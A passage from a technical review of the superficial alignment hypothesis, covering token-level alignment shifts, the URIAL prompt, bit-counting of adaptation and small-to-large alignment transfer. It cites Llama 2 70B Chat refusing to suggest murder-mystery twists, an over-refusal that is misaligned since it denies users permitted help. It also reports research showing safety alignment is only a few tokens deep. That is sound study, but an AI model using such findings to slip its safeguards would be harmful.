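The outer sum runs over every position and every prefix that could precede it, and the inner sum runs over possible next tokens. P(prefix) is the probability that the model writes that prefix, Δp is the change in a token's probability, and q is the probability that the answer ends up aligned if that token comes next.

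Suppose a user makes a harmful request, and answers that begin with "I" are safe 95% of the time while answers that begin with "Sure" are safe 5% of the time (the numbers are invented). Moving 40 percentage points of probability from "Sure" to "I" raises S by 0.4 × 0.9, or 36 percentage points. Moving the same amount from "But" to "However" doesn't change S if both lead to safe answers equally often. A count of positions would treat the two changes alike.

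The paper infers from the formula that early tokens matter more, because a prefix becomes less probable as it gets longer. This is true of any single prefix, but the probabilities of all prefixes of a given length add up to 1. Training that changed a model's behaviour late in its answers, across many different prefixes, could therefore affect S as much as early changes would.

In the same paper, the researchers trained base models towards a behaviour such as safety, reversed the training until the models scored about the same as at the start, and then repeated the original training. The longer the first round had lasted, the faster the models relearned. This suggests that two models with similar behaviour can respond differently to later training, a difference that comparing their outputs could miss. However, the experiments used only supervised fine-tuning and models of up to 8 billion parameters.

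### Safety training and the first few tokens

There is good evidence that refusals depend mostly on a few tokens. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) used a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo without working safeguards to write a harmful answer to each of 330 harmful instructions. They measured the KL divergence between aligned and base versions of Llama 2 7B and Gemma 7B at each token of these answers. In both families, the divergence was much higher over the first few tokens than later.

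Unlike Lin and colleagues, Qi and colleagues compared the models on answers that neither model had written. Low divergence late in the answer is therefore less reassuring. It suggests that safety training did little to change how the model continues once a harmful answer is under way, whereas agreement in the dog example suggests that the base model could already give the right answer.

Qi and colleagues also tested directly how much the opening words matter. The Llama 2 7B base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions. When they started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", the rate dropped to 2.1%. For Gemma 7B, it dropped from 85.4% to 1.0%. This is stronger evidence than the KL curve because they changed the opening and observed the effect. The base models had evidently learned from ordinary text how a refusal continues.

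Qi and colleagues attribute the pattern to how developers train models for safety. People who write example answers have little reason to write one that begins by helping with a crime and then refuses. In RLHF, a model that has learned to open with a refusal almost never produces the harmful text that the reward model would penalise. So neither method does much to train the model to refuse after it has started a harmful answer.

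The depth of safety alignment depends on the training method, however. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) found that DPO done in stages suppressed unsafe tokens between positions 20 and 100 on average 2.7 times as strongly as standard DPO across three models. If refusals depend mainly on their opening words, a small model could probably supply those words to a large one, but the large model's safety would then be just as shallow.

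### Newer models and other sizes

Most of the recent repeats of the count used models trained to reason. In *The Imitation Game* (2026), supervised fine-tuning on reasoning data shifted 5.5% of positions, while reinforcement learning shifted only 0.2%. For chat models, the most useful repeat is by Fei and colleagues, who compared base and aligned versions of Llama 2 70B, Gemma 2 27B and OLMo 7B on mathematics, general knowledge and open-ended requests.

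In token-by-token comparisons, base models tended to be unsure at the positions where alignment changed the token. When Llama 2 70B gave its top token a probability below 10% on school mathematics, its chat version had a different top token more than 90% of the time. The base model's top token had a probability below 50% at more than 80% of the shifted positions, but at only 11% of all positions. This supports a modest version of the hypothesis, in which alignment mostly determines the token where the base model gave no token a high probability.

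Fei and colleagues also compared aligned models of different sizes. They took the shifted positions of the large pair in each family and checked how often the large aligned model's token was among the small aligned model's top three:

| Small and large aligned models | School mathematics | General knowledge | Open-ended requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7B and 70B | 82.6% | 65.4% | 69.7% |
| Gemma 2, 2B and 27B | 87.6% | 58.2% | 59.6% |
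| OLMo, 1B and 7B | 38.0% | 42.7% | 46.9% |

They conclude that aligned models of different sizes usually produce similar tokens at these positions. That seems fair for Llama 2 and Gemma 2, although on general knowledge the token was still outside the small model's top three choices more than a third of the time. For OLMo, it was outside the top three more than half the time on every task. Being in the top three is also a fairly loose standard, since the small model might give its third choice a probability of only a few percent.

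More importantly, the table compares only the aligned models and leaves out the small base model. Suppose alignment moves "However" from eighth to first place in the large model, and "However" is second in the small aligned model. The table counts this as agreement. But if "However" was also second in the small base model, with the same probability, then the small model's alignment shift for it would be zero, and adding that shift to the large base model would not boost the token. The table also leaves out positions where alignment changed the small model's choice but not the large one's, where transfer could introduce mistakes.

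The amount of change may depend on model size. *When Does Continual Pre-Training Help?* (2026) further pretrained instruction-tuned models of several sizes on clinical text and compared how often they used each token before and after. Token frequencies changed most in the smallest models. This is weak evidence about chat training, because the extra pretraining was meant to teach medicine rather than alignment, and token frequencies are a poor measure of behaviour.

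No published study appears to have tested whether alignment changes the same tokens in small and large models from the same family. Lin and colleagues studied three base-and-aligned pairs, all 7B models, and Fei and colleagues located shifted positions only in the largest pair of each family. Comparing a small pair with a larger one would not be hard using the Llama 2 models.

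## Alignment by prompt, and how little information adaptation needs

In the token-by-token comparisons, a base model could often continue an assistant's answer correctly once it had the opening words, so a longer text might make it write the whole answer like an assistant. Lin and colleagues tried this by placing a fixed prompt before each user's question without changing the base model's weights, a method researchers call in-context alignment. Vergara-Browne and colleagues later counted the bits in prompts and other adaptations to measure how little information a base model needs to do a task well.

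### The URIAL prompt

The prompt is called URIAL, short for "Untuned LLMs with Restyled In-context Alignment". It begins with a system message that Lin and colleagues adapted from Llama 2 Chat's. The message introduces a series of conversations with an AI assistant, whose answers must be helpful, well-structured and engaging, without false or harmful content. The assistant may decline to discuss controversial topics. Three example questions with answers follow. They cover common types of renewable energy, how a detective can get a confession without violating the suspect's rights, and the best way to torture a friend who stole money. The whole prompt is 1,011 tokens long and stays the same for every question.

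"Restyled" refers to the example answers. An ordinary answer about renewable energy might only list solar and wind power. The URIAL answer greets the user, explains each source in a numbered list, sums up and offers further help. The answer about torture sympathises with the user, refuses, and suggests reporting any crime to the authorities. Lin and colleagues took this style from ChatGPT and GPT-4, and chose the wording using what they had learned about shifted tokens. The prompt therefore partly describes what alignment training had done to other models.

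They tested it on the same 1,000 instructions as in their token counts. GPT-4 scored answers to the ordinary instructions from 1 to 5 for helpfulness, clarity, factuality, depth and engagement, while ChatGPT scored answers to the safety tests. These are the averages over all six qualities:

| Base model | With a plain template | With URIAL | Official aligned model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 2.90 | 4.33 | 4.47 |
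| Mistral 7B | not reported | 4.63 | 4.44 |
| Llama 2 70B | 3.33 | 4.74 | 4.67 |

With the prompt, two of the three base models scored higher than their official aligned versions. The third, Llama 2 7B, scored lower, and nearly all of the gap came from safety, where the prompted model scored 4.29 and the chat model 5.00. On the other five qualities, the prompted model averaged 4.34 and the chat model 4.36. Adding five more examples to the prompt, one of them about safety, raised the safety score to 4.97 but lowered the other five scores.

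Human annotators compared answers to 100 of the instructions. They preferred prompted Mistral 7B in 20.0% of cases and its aligned version in 8.9%, and called the rest ties. For Llama 2 70B, the figures were 16.5% and 8.4%. With a prompt of only a page and a half, the models therefore answered about as well as their aligned versions most of the time.

The scores suggest that the style of the examples mattered more than their subject. Llama 2 7B averaged 3.18 with ordinary, unstyled examples. The average rose to 3.72 when Lin and colleagues chose the examples most similar to each test question from 800,000 question-and-answer pairs, but this was still well below the 4.33 the model reached with three fixed, styled examples. However, the scale gave points for clarity and engagement, so it was likely to reward style.

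More surprisingly, the prompt raised Llama 2 7B's factuality score from 3.14 to 4.16, although the prompt contains no facts about most of the test questions. It may have helped the model use knowledge that the plain template didn't bring out. But GPT-4 may also have rated answers higher because they were well presented, as crowd workers did when Gudibande and colleagues showed them confident imitations of ChatGPT.

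The aligned models were also sometimes easy to beat. When a user asked for a good twist for a murder mystery, Llama 2 70B Chat refused because murder mysteries might cause discomfort, while the prompted base model suggested ten twists. Lin and colleagues expect that developers may still need to train models for coding, mathematics and interactive agents. The open models they tested, including the prompted ones, were weaker at coding and mathematics than OpenAI's.

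### One prompt at two sizes

The same prompt raised Llama 2 7B's average score by 1.43 points and Llama 2 70B's by 1.41. The near match is partly a coincidence, since the larger model started higher and no score can exceed 5. Still, the result is evidence that a written description of how to behave can work across a tenfold difference in model size.

The larger model also worked with a shorter prompt. When Lin and colleagues kept only the example about renewable energy, Llama 2 70B still averaged 4.62, and its safety score was 4.88, compared with 1.50 for the plain template. This version contained no example of a refusal, so the rules in the system message seem to have been enough. The smaller model followed the same rules less reliably, scoring 4.29 for safety with all three examples, against 4.96 for the larger one.

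Giving a large model a prompt is quite different from giving it a small model's alignment shift. For a prompt c, a question x and an answer y, the change in the large model's log-probability is

log p_large(y | c, x) − log p_large(y | x)

Both terms come from the large model. Cross-scale transfer instead adds

log p_small,aligned(y | x) − log p_small,base(y | x)

where both terms come from small models. Suppose a user asks which medicines interact with a rare drug. A prompt that asks for detailed answers can lead the 70B model to list the interactions it knows. The 7B shift raises and lowers the probability of each token according to what alignment did to a model that may barely know the drug.

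URIAL's success at both sizes therefore doesn't show that small and large models have similar alignment shifts. Lin and colleagues did not check whether the prompt changed the same tokens in both models, and it need not have, because two models can follow the same instruction through quite different changes in token probabilities.

### Imitating an aligned model's answers

A prompted base model could match an aligned model's scores while giving quite different answers. Lake and colleagues therefore tested whether prompts could make the Llama 2 7B base model reproduce the answers of Llama 2 7B Chat. They used 434 short questions on disputed subjects and 50 open-ended questions from the LIMA data. To compare two answers, they reduced each to its set of word stems, then divided the number of shared stems by the number of distinct stems across both. The score ranges from 0 for no shared stems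 to 1 for identical sets.

For each question they sampled five answers from the prompted base model and compared them with an answer from the chat model. On the disputed subjects the similarities were:

| Prompt given to the base model | Closest of five answers | Average answer |
|---|---|---|
| Plain template | 0.11 | 0.04 |
| URIAL | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| URIAL, with example answers by the chat model | 0.26 | 0.22 |
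| The same, plus a summary of the chat model's answer to the test question | 0.31 | 0.25 |

The chat model's repeated answers to the same question had an average similarity of 0.36 to one another. On the open-ended questions, the gap was even smaller, with the most similar prompted answers scoring 0.33 and the chat model's own answers 0.34. Lake and colleagues conclude that current alignment methods capture the useful, assistant-like part of what a base model can already do but do not extend it.

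The comparison favors the base model because it uses the closest of five prompted answers for that model but an average for the chat model. Comparing averages on the disputed subjects gives 0.25 against 0.36. Lake and colleagues chose the closest answer to find out whether the base model can produce such answers at all, not whether it usually does. That is a reasonable test of elicitation, but it doesn't show whether a prompt can replace training, since users normally get one answer.

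The summary is a bigger problem because GPT-4 wrote it from the chat model's answer to the same question the base model was then asked, so the prompt already contained the main points. A developer who could supply such summaries would already have the aligned model. Without the summaries, the closest answers on disputed subjects reached only 0.27, even when Lake and colleagues chose examples to suit each question. The results are fairly good evidence that the base model can express given content as the chat model would, but weaker evidence that it would choose the same content.

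On the disputed subjects, GPT-4 also rated the chat model more helpful, at 4.78, than the base model, which scored 2.21 with a plain template, 4.00 with URIAL and 4.41 with the best of the other prompts. Lake and colleagues tested no models above 7B, so they could not say whether larger base models imitate their aligned versions more closely.

### Where the prompt falls short

Later tests were less kind to URIAL. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), in *Is In-Context Learning Sufficient for Instruction Following in LLMs?*, used MT-Bench, a set of 80 questions, each with a follow-up, on which GPT-4 scores the answers from 1 to 10. Only 8% of Lin and colleagues' instructions had come from this test. The selection below covers both answers:

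| Base model | First answer: URIAL | First answer: aligned | Second answer: URIAL | Second answer: aligned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 5.75 | 7.14 | 3.91 | 5.91 |
| Llama 2 70B | 7.61 | 7.37 | 6.61 | 7.03 |
| Mistral 7B v0.1 | 7.49 | 7.31 | 5.86 | 6.39 |
| Llama 3 8B | 6.84 | 8.29 | 4.65 | 7.42 |
| Llama 3 70B | 7.71 | 8.96 | 5.09 | 8.51 |
| GPT-4 | 7.96 | 8.96 | 5.04 | 9.03 |

In these tests, the thousand-token prompt matched official alignment training on first answers only for Llama 2 70B and Mistral 7B v0.1, which were both in the original study. From Llama 2 70B to Llama 3 70B, the prompted model's first-answer score rose only from 7.61 to 7.71, while the aligned model's rose from 7.37 to 8.96. This suggests that the original result depended partly on how good the official alignment training was at the time.

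The drop on second answers is more simply explained by the lack of follow-up questions in URIAL's examples. When Zhao and colleagues extended the three examples to two turns each, the second-answer score of Llama 3.1 8B rose from 5.31 to 6.44, so part of the gap came from the missing two-turn format. Their best two-turn prompt reached 6.71, about a point below the aligned model's 7.73.

First-answer scores rose until the prompt held 10 to 30 good examples, then leveled off. Zhao and colleagues also searched for the three best examples to add to URIAL. Adding them raised Llama 3.1 8B's first-answer score on MT-Bench from 6.95 to 7.81, while the aligned model scored 8.27. But they picked the examples by their effect on MT-Bench scores. On AlpacaEval 2.0, a separate test, the same examples raised the model's win rate against GPT-4 Turbo only from 7.3% to 8.2%.

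Zhao and colleagues removed or scrambled parts of the examples to find out what the base model takes from them. Mistral 7B v0.2 scored 6.52 on first answers with no examples and 6.99 with URIAL's three. Showing only the answers worked almost as well, at 6.94. Showing only the questions was worse than showing nothing, at 5.90, and pairing questions with answers from a different kind of task lowered the score to 4.13. The model seems to copy the manner of the answers it sees, even when it doesn't suit the question. Removing the rules from the system message made little difference, but MT-Bench doesn't test refusals, where the rules probably matter more.

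Zhao and colleagues attribute the high score without any examples to decoding, the way a program picks tokens from the model's probabilities. They always took the most likely token and penalised repetition, as Lin and colleagues had. When they let the program pick tokens more randomly, the base model's answers got much worse, while the aligned model's hardly changed. This fits the evidence that alignment concentrates probability on fewer tokens, since always taking the top token gives a base model some of the same effect. But decoding alone doesn't explain Lin and colleagues' results, because they used similar settings with their plain template, which still scored far lower than URIAL.

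Zhao and colleagues then used the same examples either in a prompt or for fine-tuning. On first answers, the two methods did about equally well for Mistral 7B v0.2 with up to 50 examples. For Llama 3.1 8B, prompting was better with 3 to 30 examples, and fine-tuning needed 2,000 or more to catch up. But fine-tuning was clearly better on second answers, even though the examples had no second turns. So the same text can affect a model differently depending on whether it is used for fine-tuning or put in the prompt.

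### Counting adaptation in bits

The information reading puts prompts and training data on one scale, the length of the shortest program that reaches a chosen score. When the program has no pretrained model to use, Vergara-Browne and colleagues write this length, the complexity of a task T at a target score δ, as

C(T_δ) = min { length(P) : score(P) ≥ δ }

The score is the program's average over questions drawn from the task. If the program can also use a model with weights θ, this becomes

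C(T_δ | θ) = min { length(P) : score(P with θ) ≥ δ }

The amount of information a model contains about a task is the length of the program needed to do the task without the model, minus the length needed with it. For solving 90% of school mathematics problems, the program without the model would presumably be enormous, because it would have to handle English as well as arithmetic. The superficial alignment hypothesis predicts that the program with the model is short.

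In the experiments, each program is a Python script plus a file. Both count towards its length, but standard software libraries do not. A prompt program's file holds examples, which the script places before each test question. If the file holds training data instead, the script fine-tunes the model on it before testing. The file can also hold an adapter, a set of extra parameters trained in advance and, in the simplest version, stored at 16 bits each. LoRA, the usual kind of adapter, leaves the original weights fixed and adds pairs of small matrices to the model's layers.

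The program uses the model's predictions to compress the text it stores. A token to which the model gives probability p takes −log₂ p bits, so a token with a probability of 50% takes 1 bit and one with a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes 10. A worked solution therefore adds very little to the program's length if the model gives most of its tokens a high probability.

Vergara-Browne and colleagues tested three open models, SmolLM3 3B and the 7B and 32B versions of Olmo 3. Without adaptation, they solved from 2.6% to 29.6% of the GSM8K problems. With a program of 4,358 bits (about 545 bytes), Olmo 3 32B solved 72.2%. Another program, of 3,992 bits, raised Olmo 3 7B's BLEU score, a measure of overlap with human translations, from 22.6 to 34.4 for English to French.

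Most of the shortest programs were prompts, and the script for a prompt program alone takes 3,704 bits. If the 4,358-bit program was a prompt, its compressed examples took up only about 650 bits. At such lengths, the total depends more on how compactly someone can write the script than on the task.

Training data gave the best scores at medium lengths and adapters at the longest. Improvement also slowed. Olmo 3 32B reached 78.4% with about 1.2 million bits, the size of an image file, so about 275 times as much information added only six points.

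Vergara-Browne and colleagues also measured how post-training changes these lengths. Their best GSM8K score for pretrained Olmo 3 7B, 67.6%, took a program of about 5 million bits. The best score on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows instructions such as "use only lowercase", took 25 million bits. For the post-trained model, programs longer than about 10,000 bits hardly improved either score. They conclude that pretraining makes high scores possible and that post-training makes them far easier to reach, which is close to the elicitation reading.

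Vergara-Browne and colleagues acknowledge that this comparison is flawed because the post-training data for both model families included training material for GSM8K and IFEval. They ran two more tasks to separate out this effect, but the figures above come from GSM8K and IFEval. The pretrained models were also saved before a further training stage, which added 150 billion tokens for Olmo 3 7B and 3.2 trillion for SmolLM3. Some of what the researchers credit to post-training may have come from that stage.

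SmolLM3 is a harder case for the hypothesis. The GSM8K score of the model before post-training kept rising until the program used to adapt it reached about 50 billion bits, roughly the size of all 3 billion of its weights at 16 bits each. In effect, the best program found replaced the whole model. Even then, the model scored 58.4%, while the post-trained version reached 82.8%.

But every measured length is only an upper limit, and a much shorter program might do as well. *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters* (Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues, 2026) gives good reason to suspect this. It used reinforcement learning to train 13 parameters (26 bytes, or 208 bits), which brought a Qwen2.5 model to 91% on GSM8K. Supervised fine-tuning needed updates 100 to 1,000 times larger to do as well. Most of Vergara-Browne and colleagues' adapters came from supervised fine-tuning, so their adapter lengths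 could be much too high. The two results are not directly comparable, though, because the 208 bits leave out the script and Qwen2.5 had unusually strong mathematical pretraining.

A short program can also be hard to find. Vergara-Browne and colleagues count the length of the finished program but not the computing time or data used to find it. The 13 parameters came from a training process that had to try and score many solutions. A developer who knows that a few hundred bits are enough still has to work out which bits to use.

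The scale is still useful for comparing claims about how much fine-tuning adds. An earlier method compressed the difference between a base and a fine-tuned model to about one bit per parameter, which would be 3 billion bits for SmolLM3. Anyone with the mathematics training set can repeat the fine-tuning, and that set takes only about 30 million bits. Retraining only a model's output layer, which other researchers used to define superficial knowledge, also produced longer programs with lower scores.

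The definition also helps settle part of the dispute over whether more examples keep improving a skill. Raghavendra and colleagues, like Lambert, took such improvement as evidence that the hypothesis was incomplete. Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that this is why their definition includes a target score, since a task can need little information to reach one score and much more to reach a higher one. For Olmo 3 32B, a few thousand bits are enough for 72% on GSM8K, while none of the programs they tried got much beyond 78%. Both sides can accept these figures but disagree about whether the hypothesis means only that a score like 72% needs little information, or also that higher scores don't need much more.

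### Using one model's program on another

All of these lengths are conditional on one model's weights. A 7B model and a 70B model may each have a short program even if no short program works for both. Whether a program for one model works on another depends largely on what the program contains.

An adapter is a list of numbers fitted to one model's weights, so there is no reason to expect the 13 parameters from Qwen2.5 to help a different model. A prompt compressed using one model's probabilities would fail too, because a model with different probabilities would decode the same bits into different text. Plain text is easier to reuse. The uncompressed URIAL prompt, which takes about 15,000 bits with Llama 2's vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, worked at both 7B and 70B. But the same text can have very different effects on models of different sizes, as the LIMO examples did on competition mathematics.

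People wrote URIAL for base models in general. Prompts that a program has optimised for one model are a harder test, and the results are mixed:

- *Benchmarking Prompt Optimization of Large Language Models With Chess* (2026) reports 49 cases in which one model received a prompt optimised for another. Average accuracy on chess puzzles rose in 31 cases and fell in 16. A weaker model's prompt raised DeepSeek V4 Pro from 14.5% to 17.6%.
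- In *Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which used a test of whether one sentence follows from another, most borrowed prompts made no difference or did harm. The average change in accuracy was −1.4%.
- *One Model, Many Modes* (2026) describes ten prompts for more varied creative writing, found on a 1.7B Qwen3 model and then given to two larger ones. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the average novelty score was at least 3.6 for every prompt. On Qwen3-32B, three of the ten scored below 2.4, lower than any of them had on the small model.

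The Qwen3 results are the most relevant to transfer between sizes, because the two larger models belong to the same family and have similar total sizes, yet responded differently to the same text. But these results cover only one dataset, and the researchers ran both larger models at reduced precision. *Prompt-Model Interaction Reaches the Fixed Points* (2026) cites earlier work that also found that the best prompt templates do not carry over between models, even within a family.

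Making a prompt as short as possible for one model may make it harder to reuse on others. *How Much Prompt Is Enough?* (2026) shortened prompts for one model at a time and tested each on five others. Most still worked, but one shortened for Qwen 2.5 32B failed on all five, possibly because it left out details that Qwen could fill in and the others could not. The shortest program for one model could therefore be a poor choice for another.

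A transferred alignment shift is a long program. To apply the Llama 2 7B shift to Llama 2 70B, the program has to include both 7B models, which take up about 224 billion bits at 16 bits per parameter. That is roughly 50 million times the length of the program that brought Olmo 3 32B to 72.2%.

If the small base model is treated as given, along with the large one, a short program might align the small model, and a few more lines of code could add the resulting shift in its log-probabilities to those of the large model. The total program would again be short, but the definition doesn't guarantee that the combination would score well, because the short program reached its target score on the small model alone. If that program were a prompt, a developer could give it to the 70B model instead.

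## Why a small change need not be the same change in a larger model

Adding a small model's alignment shift to a large base model makes sense only if the shift resembles what alignment would have done to the large model. Mitchell and colleagues and Fei and colleagues both motivate their transfer methods with the idea behind the superficial alignment hypothesis. Getting from there to transfer takes three premises:

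1. The small model's alignment shift is mostly a change of style.
2. The large model's shift, if developers aligned it directly, would also be mostly a change of style.
3. In any given context, the change of style raises and lowers the same tokens by the same factors at both sizes.
4. Therefore the small model's shift can stand in for the large model's.

The first premise has fairly good support, at least for chat models of about 7 billion parameters, where the frequently shifted tokens in the token counts were mostly greetings, connectives and refusals. The second premise has somewhat less support. LIMA had 65 billion parameters, the URIAL prompt worked on a 70B model, and Fei and colleagues found that large base models usually had low confidence at the positions where alignment changed their choice.

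The third premise is a different kind of claim because it concerns whether two shifts are the same. A shift is a function that takes a context and a possible next token and returns a number. Two shifts can both be mostly zero and mostly about style without being equal. The closest to direct evidence is Fei and colleagues' finding that large and small aligned models often prefer similar tokens, but they compared the aligned models rather than the shifts.

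Less direct evidence comes from *Small-to-Large Generalization* (2025), which compared how well models with 37 million and 760 million parameters predicted test text after training on various datasets. Across datasets, the small model's results predicted the large model's very well, but the match was weaker for individual examples. This is encouraging for using small models to learn about large ones, but transfer works on individual tokens, where agreement is likely to be worse than on average.

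*Contrastive Weak-to-strong Generalization* (2025) trains strong models on preference signals from weak ones. It reports much larger improvements in a 7B model when the signals come from another 7B model than when they come from a 1.5B model. This is consistent with shifts matching less well as the gap in size grows, but a 7B model may also give better signals than a 1.5B model, whichever model receives them.

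### Deriving the transfer formula

The formula for transfer comes from Mitchell and colleagues' emulated fine-tuning, and its derivation starts from the reward maximisation behind RLHF. If training maximises a reward r with a KL penalty of weight β, the best aligned model is

aligned(y | x) = base(y | x) × exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

where Z(x) is the number that makes the probabilities of all responses to prompt x add up to 1. Taking logarithms and rearranging gives

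r(x, y) / β = log aligned(y | x) − log base(y | x) + log Z(x)

The first two terms on the right are the alignment shift. The last is the same for every response to a prompt, so it has no effect on which response is better. Using the small model's implicit reward to align the large base model, with the same β, gives

transferred(y | x) ∝ large base(y | x) × small aligned(y | x) / small base(y | x)

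The sign ∝ means that the right-hand side still needs rescaling so that the probabilities add up to 1.

The large model's penalty can differ from the small model's. Zhu and colleagues raise the ratio of the small models to the power 1/γ, where γ is the large model's penalty weight divided by the small model's. In their dialogue experiment γ was 0.1, so they trained the large model towards the tenth power of the ratio. A response that alignment made 10% more likely in the small model should become about 2.6 times as likely in the large one, before rescaling. Any error in the small model's shift also grows tenfold.

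*Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) shows where the approximation enters. The large aligned model's scores exactly equal the large base model's scores plus the difference between the two. Transfer keeps the base model's scores but replaces that difference with the one between a small aligned model and a small base model. The derivation shows what the best large model would be if the small model's implicit reward were the right one, but it doesn't show that the replacement is accurate.

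The replacement is exact in one ideal case, when developers train both model sizes on the same reward function with the same β and both reach the optimum. Each shift is then r/β minus a constant for the prompt, so the transferred model is identical to the large model trained directly. This is probably the best theoretical reason to believe the third premise.

Supervised fine-tuning has a different ideal case, in which the premise fails. Suppose both models learn to match the example answers perfectly, so that they end up with the same distribution over responses, D. Each model's shift is then log D minus its base model's log-probability, so the two shifts differ by exactly as much as the base models' log-probabilities do. Adding the small model's shift to the large base model produces D × large base / small base, which is a distorted version of the correct distribution, D.

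Real fine-tuning does not come close to a perfect match, so the actual error should be smaller. But the difference between base models could easily be larger than the effect of fine-tuning. *Establishing a Scale for Kullback-Leibler Divergence in Language Models Across Various Settings* (2025) found a median KL divergence of 0.40 bits per byte of text between 66 fine-tuned models and their base models, and 0.95 between random pairs of models of the same type. Not all of those random pairs consisted of a small and a large base model, so the figures are only a rough guide.

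Some researchers state the third premise as an assumption. Ding, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *W2S-AlignTree*, use a small model's shift to guide a search through a larger model's possible answers. To justify this, they assume that the small aligned model's probability for each response is proportional to the large aligned model's probability raised to some power α, and that the same holds for the two base models. The small shift is then α times the large shift plus a constant, so both shifts rank responses in the same order.

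The assumption about base models is very strong, because it implies that the small base model ranks every possible response exactly as the large one does. In the Yo-Yo Ma example, the small base model gave Paris and a wrong city equal probability, while the large one gave them 0.35 and 0.05. Raising those two numbers to the same power makes them equal only if the power is zero. If the assumption were true, the large model would contain no knowledge that the small one lacked. Ding and colleagues concede that real models may not fit the assumption, so they add an error term. They say the error does no harm if it is small or roughly the same for all candidate answers, but they did not measure it. Their assumptions are also stronger than transfer requires, because the shifts could match even if the base models did not.

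### From whole responses to single tokens

The transfer formula gives the probability of a whole response, and rescaling it would require summing over every possible response. In practice, programs apply the formula one token at a time and rescale over the vocabulary at each step.

When all the models are the same size, the token-by-token rule gives exactly the same result as the formula for whole responses. When the sizes differ, it usually does not, because rescaling at each step discards information about what is likely to follow. *Metropolis-Hastings Dominates Importance Resampling for Policy Composition* (2026) describes the same problem for products of models in general, where the token-by-token rule leaves out a factor for the rest of the response.

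This missing factor matters for transfer because a token's shift depends partly on the model's ability. Ding and colleagues show mathematically that, in an ideally trained model, the shift of a token in the middle of a response equals the change in the expected value of finishing the response from there. That value depends on how well the model's own base model would continue the response.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a mathematics answer can open with either a first step or a direct guess, and that every base model chooses each opening half the time. The large base model gets the right answer 60% of the time after a first step and 10% after a guess. For the small model, the figures are 3% and 2%. Ideal training makes right answers 20 times as likely relative to wrong ones. In the large model, this favours the first step by a factor of 4.3, because working in steps helps it reach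 the right answer. In the small model, the factor is only 1.14. A directly aligned large model would therefore open with a first step 81% of the time, but the token-by-token rule, which applies the small model's factor to the large model, would do so only 53% of the time.

Both models in this example received the same reward and reached the optimum, so the formula for whole responses would have been exact, but their token shifts still differ. This is a more specific version of the worry about the elicitation reading, that a small model's training cannot show which habits would work well in a more capable model.

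The approximation may do little harm in other cases. To predict the result of training on a new reward, *PoEM* (Hamidieh, Daras and Torralba, 2026) combined the shifts of several models that had learned different rewards. In tests on language models trained from the same 0.6B model, the token-by-token rule differed from the exact product by 0.6 to 2.7 nats per 96-token response (a nat is a difference of 1 in natural log-probability). But the token-by-token rule was closer than the exact product to the directly trained model in all six settings. The rewards in these tests measured textual features such as vocabulary and formality, so the value of an opening probably depended much less on ability than in mathematics.

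### The exact error

Let e be the small model's shift for a response minus the shift that the large model would have had if developers had aligned it directly. The directly aligned large model is the large base model multiplied by the exponential of its own shift. The transferred model uses the small shift instead, so

transferred(y | x) = directly aligned(y | x) × exp(e) / E[exp(e)]

where E is the average over responses sampled from the directly aligned large model. Taking the logarithm of the ratio between the two models and averaging it gives the KL divergence from the directly aligned model to the transferred one:

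KL(directly aligned ‖ transferred) = log E[exp(e)] − E[e]

Hamidieh and colleagues derive the same identity in the other direction, averaging over responses from the combined model. For small e, the right-hand side is about half the variance of e. If e is 5 for every response to a prompt, both terms equal 5 and cancel, so a constant error is harmless and only errors that differ between responses matter. For the token-by-token rule, the identity holds at each position, where e is the difference between the two shifts for a single token. The divergences add up over the response.

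The identity also shows how similar the shifts must be for transfer to help. Suppose they vary by the same amount across responses and have correlation ρ. The variance of e is then 2(1 − ρ) times the variance of either shift. Without transfer, the large base model's distance from the aligned one is about half the variance of the large shift. To this approximation, transfer at full strength multiplies that distance by 2(1 − ρ), so it brings the large model closer to its aligned version only if ρ is above 0.5. If the shifts are uncorrelated, it doubles the distance.

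Transfer is safe at positions where both shifts are small. If neither shift exceeds 0.1 nats in either direction for any possible token, the error e lies between −0.2 and 0.2, and Hoeffding's lemma limits the KL divergence at that position to 0.02 nats. But transfer is safe there because it changes almost nothing. Most of its effect is at positions where alignment changed the small model a lot, and having few such positions doesn't limit the error at each one. If the small model's shift for a token is +2 nats and the large model's would have been −2, the error is 4 nats, whether such positions make up 5% of the response or 50%.

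The variance approximation can also fail badly when the error is large for a rare response. Suppose the directly aligned model gives one response once in a thousand tries, with e = 10 for that response and e = 0 for all others. Half the variance is 0.05, but the true divergence is 3.1 nats, and the transferred model gives this response 96% of the time. Hamidieh and colleagues warn of the same failure when a response exploits a flaw in the reward but is missing from the sample used for checking.

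Such errors could come from tokens that the small base model considers nearly impossible. Liu and colleagues show that the formula can be rewritten as the small aligned model's probability for a token, multiplied by the ratio of the large base model's probability to the small base model's. Mitchell and colleagues note that this ratio can become extremely large for unlikely tokens, which the models may also predict poorly. They tried using the ratio only for the small aligned model's most likely tokens. The mildest version reduced factual errors only from 0.300 to 0.289 per prompt, and stricter versions increased them to about 0.35. Extreme ratios therefore don't seem to have been a major problem in their tests, though an average over ordinary prompts could miss a rare failure.

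### A style example and a content example

The numbers in these two examples are invented. In the first, the models choose how to begin a reply to a user, and in the second, they choose between a right and a wrong answer.

| Choice | Large base | Small base | Small aligned | Ratio of small models | Transferred |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Style: a greeting | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 7 | 0.83 |
| Style: another question | 0.70 | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.125 | 0.05 |
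| Style: a bare answer | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 2 | 0.12 |
| Content: the right answer | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.2 | 0.50 |
| Content: the wrong answer | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 1.8 | 0.50 |

In the style example, multiplying the large base model's probabilities by the ratios gives 1.4, 0.0875 and 0.2. Dividing each product by their sum, 1.6875, gives the last column. The large base model usually continued with another question, as a web page listing questions might, but after transfer it nearly always greets the user as an assistant would.

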